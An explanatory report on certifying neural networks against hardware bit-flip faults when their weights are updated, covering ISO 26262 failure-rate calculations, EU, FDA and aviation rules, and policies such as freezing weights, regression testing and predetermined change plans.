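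IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on average for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft networks. It checks every case again with the new weights, so the result is as reliable as a proof from scratch. But these proofs also concern changed inputs, such as slightly brighter images, not hardware faults. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), which studies the reuse of partial proofs across many similar queries, warns that simple reuse can hurt performance. In one of its tests, the existing approach was only 1.02 times as fast as no reuse, while a more selective one was 1.4 times as fast.

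The two kinds of proof could in principle be combined, though neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wei and Liu tried this. A verifier could let every weight vary within a small interval, to allow for updates, and let one weight at a time vary over the much wider range that a bit flip can produce. A successful proof would cover single-parameter faults in every version of the network whose weights stay inside the intervals. But the extra intervals would loosen the bounds, and BFAVerifier already runs out of time on some small networks without them.

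## What certification requires when a network's weights change

Regulators see a fault-injection result as part of a safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in its stated use. The result is one factor in a failure rate, along with how often faults occur and how many of them the hardware catches. The more the safety case relies on this result, the more a weight update can undermine the argument.

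### From fault injection to a failure rate

The basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

dangerous failure rate = raw fault rate × share of faults not caught × share of uncaught faults that are dangerous

The raw fault rate comes from the chip maker's data or from beam tests, and engineers express it in FIT, here meaning faults per billion hours. The second number describes protection such as error-correcting codes, and the third comes from fault injection. If an update keeps the size and format of the weights, only the third should change.

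ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, grades safety functions by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most critical. According to In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, the failure rate must stay below 10 FIT at level D and below 100 FIT at level C. The 100 FIT limit is only a recommendation at level B, and level A has no target. This evaluation falls under clause 9 of Part 5, the hardware part, which dates from the first edition, ISO (2011).

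The target applies to a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as braking for a pedestrian in the car's path. It covers random failures in all the hardware that could violate the goal, including the camera and the brake controller. Infineon, a chip maker, uses this total failure rate but notes that the standard also lets engineers evaluate each cause of a violation separately.

Suppose that the memory holding the carmaker's pedestrian detector has a raw fault rate of 500 FIT, and that no other hardware ever fails. Before retraining, 1% of uncaught faults are dangerous, and afterwards 3% are:

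| Version | Faults caught | Dangerous share of uncaught faults | Dangerous failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no protection | 0% | 1% | 5 FIT |
| Retrained, no protection | 0% | 3% | 15 FIT |
| Original, protected | 99% | 1% | 0.05 FIT |
| Retrained, protected | 99% | 3% | 0.15 FIT |
| Any weights, protected | 99% | 100% at most | 5 FIT at most |

The original detector meets the 10 FIT target without protection, but the retrained one does not. If protection catches 99% of faults, the rate stays at or below 5 FIT whatever the weights are. The carmaker can reuse that argument after every update, whereas an argument based on the network's own fault tolerance needs a new measurement each time.

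A smaller rise in failure rate could also make the detector fail ISO 26262's requirements. Fasfous and colleagues found that adversarial training raised one classifier's mean failure rate by 95%. The same rise would take the unprotected detector from 5 to 9.75 FIT, just inside the target. But ISO 26262 has a second target at level D, the single-point fault metric. At most 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware may come from faults that directly violate the safety goal. The original detector is exactly at that limit, with 5 FIT out of 500, so the retrained one would exceed it.

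In a real car, the detector's memory shares the 10 FIT with everything else. If the memory is allotted 1 FIT, the worst case of 5 FIT is too high, and protection alone would have to catch 99.8% of faults. The carmaker could also combine protection with a measurement of how many uncaught faults are dangerous. If protection catches 99% of faults, the rate stays within 1 FIT as long as no more than 20% of the uncaught faults are dangerous. The carmaker would still have to measure this percentage after each update, but a rough estimate is enough. If 300 injections put it at 3%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

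Those injections have to reproduce the faults that the protection misses, such as several bit flips in the same stored word. The metric also has to match the safety goal. Counting every changed prediction as a failure is too broad if the detector mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian and the car brakes for both.

### Which protection works for any weights

Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that the most critical systems are allowed about one dangerous failure per billion hours, or 1 FIT. Meeting that limit requires handling random errors, such as flipped memory bits, as well as design mistakes.

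*Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, lists several protections for neural networks in aircraft. These include running three copies of the network and taking a majority vote, and using radiation-hardened chips, both of which the paper calls expensive. Error-correcting codes are a third option. All three work on bits or whole outputs, so they catch a fault without any information about what the weights should be.

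Other protections depend on the network they protect. Forsberg and colleagues describe a small second network that monitors the first for signs of a critical error. It worked well on road signs, but developers have to train it, and an update to the main network could change the patterns it learned to recognise. The same applies to checks for unusually large activations, such as those Li and colleagues tested. If the 99% in the carmaker's calculation comes from a check of this kind, it needs to be measured again too.

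Memory protection can also leave too many faults elsewhere on the chip. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues tested a commercial accelerator design for running small networks. They injected over 2 million faults per network into a register-transfer simulation, and assumed that codes protected the memory. They compared the results with a portion of the 10 FIT target, set in proportion to the accelerator's share of the chip's area.

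All four sizes of the accelerator fell short, even though Tyagi and colleagues left out crashes. The rate of silent errors also depended on the network. CifarNet, a small image classifier, had the lowest rate on every size, and the speech recogniser Wav2Letter had the highest.

Duplicating the whole processor would have doubled its area. Tyagi and colleagues found they could meet the target with 38% more area by duplicating only two blocks, the one that directs the flow of data and the one that decodes weights, and hardening the storage cells in two others. But they also found that the most sensitive blocks differed between networks, and they warn that a scheme designed around a few networks might not protect others well enough. Selective protection therefore makes reliability depend partly on the network again. They compared different network designs rather than different weights for one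 design, so an ordinary weight update would probably have a smaller effect.

After a fault is caught, the hardware still has to repair the value, or the car has to reach a safe state before the error does harm. The beam tests showed that error correction can increase system crashes. Two detectors may catch the same share of faults even if one shuts down safely on the motorway and the other stops responding.

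### What the law requires

Three laws deal with changes to software or AI systems after approval. None mentions bit flips in trained weights, so any duty to repeat fault injection has to be inferred from more general wording.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates to cars and is binding in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU. It requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects systems that the authorities have approved, or other systems that the car needs to operate safely. New weights are a software update, so they require this assessment. The regulation does not prescribe a test of fault tolerance, but a carmaker whose safety case relies on the network's own fault tolerance could hardly assess new weights without one.

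In 2022, the US Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section allows a medical device manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

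The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system. An update that made a network more accurate but less tolerant of hardware faults could therefore affect compliance. The wording is broad enough to allow this reading, but it doesn't specify a failure rate or a test.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

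The EU AI Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through the rules for each sector. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that Article 108 of the Act amends the basic law on aviation safety, and that authorities have to apply the two together. A neighbouring article does the same for vehicles. Carmakers will therefore have to follow the Act's requirements as adopted in the vehicle rules, which may differ from the Act's own test for a substantial modification.

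### Published standards and guidance

Regulators and courts often treat standards as the measure of good practice, although standards are not laws. For carmakers, Part 5 of ISO 26262 contains the failure-rate target, and Part 8 requires developers to analyse how a change affects safety before they make it. If the failure-rate calculation uses the share of faults that are dangerous, and retraining could change that share, the analysis should lead developers to revisit the calculation.

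The 2018 edition does not specify that step for neural networks. Its software part has rules for calibration data, meaning parameter values that engineers load into a program after building it. Trained weights fit this description, but treating them as calibration data is an interpretation.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers random hardware errors in AI elements, along with design errors and wrong outputs on fault-free hardware. It also addresses keeping a system safe after release. ISO 26262 still supplies the numerical target, so the case for repeating fault injection after retraining depends on reading the two documents together.

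Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for medical devices, a manufacturer's change control plan should list the planned modifications, describe how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer should not release a modified version that fails the agreed criteria. The guidance concentrates on training data and on performance without faults. A manufacturer could add a fault-tolerance test to the criteria, but this would go beyond the guidance.

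The most detailed published text in aviation is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It gives guidance to companies seeking approval and starts from the usual assumption that only hardware fails at random. Engineers rely on a disciplined development process to keep mistakes out of software, rather than calculating a failure rate for it. Under this approach, a bit flip is a hardware failure and the weights are part of the design, but the harm a bit flip causes also depends on the weights.

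An applicant can avoid this difficulty by treating every uncaught fault as dangerous, because the calculation then doesn't depend on the weights. If the applicant instead claims that the network tolerates most faults, the weights matter again. This is also an inference, since the paper's objectives for stability and robustness concern disturbed inputs, such as sensor noise, snow and fog, not disturbed weights.

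In one objective, EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, and it names random initialisation as a possible source of instability. This analysis could account for differences between training runs if an applicant trained several networks from different seeds and compared their fault tolerance as well as their accuracy.

When a model is fine-tuned for a new or adapted task, all 15 of the concept paper's objectives for learning apply again. So do the first 11 objectives for implementation, which include checks on the hardware that will run the model. The paper allows a possible exemption from one of the seven objectives for data.

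Other changes need less work. EASA lists four:

- a new place of use, such as another airport
- a new function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft
- a new development environment
- a new hardware or software platform

In none of the four do only the weights change while the task, conditions and platform stay the same, as they would in a patch for one known mistake. A preliminary note adds that modifying previously developed models "is not warranted". This could mean that EASA discourages such changes, or that the list was written for unchanged models.

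EASA will at first accept only applications in which the machine-learning part is below the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which makes the network's fault tolerance less critical. Aviation guidance associates level C with failures that occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10,000 FIT. The 500 FIT in the carmaker's example would meet that limit even if the memory had no protection and every fault were counted as dangerous. But neutron radiation is roughly 300 times as intense at cruising altitude as at sea level, so the same memory might have 150,000 FIT in an aircraft. It would then meet the limit only if fewer than about 7% of faults were dangerous.

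The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will focus its first approvals on models that stay the same after deployment, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. The agency has already agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. This function has a low assurance level (D), and the pilot makes the decision.

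Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA wants evidence about the finished model, not only about the process that produced it. The properties it has asked for include sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Fault injection would be a natural addition, since it measures how much the output changes when the weights change.

### Drafts for aviation

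EASA is still preparing its binding rules. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. A third issue of the concept paper, also a proposal, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a human present. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

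An international standard would give both agencies a common basis. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. They had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition covers only models that do not learn in operation, and only up to assurance level C.

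The draft separates software from hardware even more sharply than EASA does. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), classify a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Processors and memory count as random hardware. The slides describe the seventh draft, so the final wording may differ.

This separation makes it easy to overlook fault tolerance. The software team can approve the new weights because they perform well on fault-free hardware. The hardware team can keep its old failure rate because the hardware has not changed. If that rate relies on an earlier fault-injection result that 1% of faults are dangerous, neither team has an obvious reason to repeat the measurement.

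Engineers can avoid applying an old fault-injection result to new weights by tying the result to one version of the weights in the safety case. In its concept paper, EASA already asks for version numbers and change control for everything that goes into a model. If the hardware analysis includes the version number of the weights tested, a new version automatically makes the old figure out of date.

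### Freezing the weights

The simplest policy is never to change the weights. All the evidence then stays valid, including lists of damaging bits and any adaptation to faults in individual chips. This policy suits a narrow function whose surroundings hardly change, such as recommending a cruising altitude.

For a pedestrian detector, the cost of freezing can be much higher than the risk from hardware faults. Suppose that the carmaker has a million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, or 0.4 billion hours in total. The old detector overlooks a pedestrian in snow, with dangerous results, once in 10 million hours:

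| Source of failure | Rate | Dangerous failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Snow mistake in the old detector | 100 FIT | 40 |
| Hardware faults, old weights | 5 FIT | 2 |
| Hardware faults, new weights | 15 FIT | 6 |

If the new weights correct the snow mistake completely, they prevent 40 dangerous failures a year and add four. But they still fail the 10 FIT target, which doesn't count the failures they prevent. ISO states that Part 5 does not address nominal performance, which is how well the system works when nothing is broken.

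There are good reasons to assess hardware faults separately from the expected safety benefits of a new detector. A carmaker can usually estimate a hardware failure rate more reliably than the number of pedestrians the detector will save, and an allowance for expected benefits would be easy to abuse. The carmaker may also have other ways to reduce the danger while it makes the new version comply, such as switching off automatic driving in snow or temporarily limiting speed. Even so, a rule that covers only hardware faults can keep the old detector on the road when it is the more dangerous of the two.

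The example also depends on the new weights being only three times as vulnerable, which the carmaker does not know unless it has tested them. At worst, every uncaught fault is dangerous, and hardware faults would cause 200 dangerous failures a year, far more than the snow would. Protection that catches 99% of faults would reduce that worst case to two a year. Hardware protection can therefore also let the carmaker release urgent fixes sooner.

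### Repeating the full assessment

Under the opposite policy, the carmaker treats each update as a new product and assumes nothing about how similar the two versions are. This is an advantage because little is known about how vulnerability changes with the size of an update. The policy suits a network trained from a new random start, or an update that arrives with a new chip or number format. EASA's treatment of fine-tuning for a new task is close to this policy.

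The drawback of a full assessment is that it delays fixes. If it takes three months, the fleet in the example will have about ten more dangerous failures in snow before the fix arrives. Developers may also respond by saving up small corrections for one large release, which leaves each mistake in service longer and makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

Fault injection can take less time than the other steps in certifying an update. The regression test for a change from 1.0% to 1.2% would take about 14 hours at the speed of a small image classifier. In that time, the snow mistake would cause about 0.06 dangerous failures across the fleet. Even if a large detector took 20 times as long, the mistake would cause only about 1.2 failures during the test. Collecting new data, driving test routes and reviewing documents are likely to take much longer, so skipping the fault-injection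 test would save little time.

### Impact analysis and a regression test

A middle option is to analyse what the update could affect and repeat only the relevant tests. This fits the change management in ISO 26262, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar approach to platform changes under EASA's guidance. The earlier certification does not automatically carry over to the new platform, and the applicant works out which objectives to reassess.

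Using impact analysis to choose which tests to repeat works well when engineers know how the system's components depend on each other. For example, a patch that doesn't affect the camera or the brakes gives no reason to test them again. The analysis is less reliable for fault tolerance, because no published experiment supports a particular threshold below which a weight change is too small to require retesting. Unless hardware protection covers the worst case, it is safer to run the fault-tolerance regression test after every change to the weights and use the analysis to decide which other tests to repeat.

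Small increases can also add up over a series of updates. Suppose the carmaker accepts an update whenever the dangerous share rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points over the previous version. Ten such updates could raise the share from 1% to 3%, and the unprotected detector would go from 5 to 15 FIT without failing a test. Each version should therefore also meet a fixed limit. If the unprotected memory is allowed the full 10 FIT, that limit is a dangerous share of 2%.

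The carmaker also has to decide what to do when the test fails. It could retrain with another seed, restore the old weights or add protection. Without a plan, engineers will be under pressure to dismiss the failure when a fix is urgent.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

With a change control plan, the manufacturer and the regulator settle these questions before the first update. US law allows this for medical devices, and the EU AI Act provides for predetermined changes to systems that continue to learn. The regulator reviews the update procedure once, and the manufacturer can then release any update that follows it and passes its tests.

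For the pedestrian detector, such a plan might allow fine-tuning on new road footage, provided that the network design, number format, rule for the quantisation scale, compiler, chip and protection stay the same. It would specify the fault model, the number of injections and what counts as a dangerous failure. An update would pass if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of injections causing dangerous failures were below 2%. If 10,000 independent injections gave a share of 1%, the upper end would be about 1.2%.

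For certification, a limit on the test result is more useful than a limit on how far the weights may move, because two networks within the same weight limit could still respond differently to a flipped exponent bit.

The plan also has to prevent a carmaker from repeating the test until a network passes. A network whose true dangerous share is exactly 2% has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the carmaker trains and tests 20 such networks, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The plan could require the carmaker to report every attempt and to retest the chosen network with new random faults.

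The main objection is that nobody can foresee every change. A fix for an unexpected mistake may need a new layer or a different number format, which would put it outside the plan when it is most urgent. Regulators also no longer review each version before release, so they depend on the manufacturer to test honestly and on records they can check afterwards. Allowing a wider range of changes makes urgent fixes more likely to qualify, but it makes the original evidence a poorer guide to the versions the plan allows.
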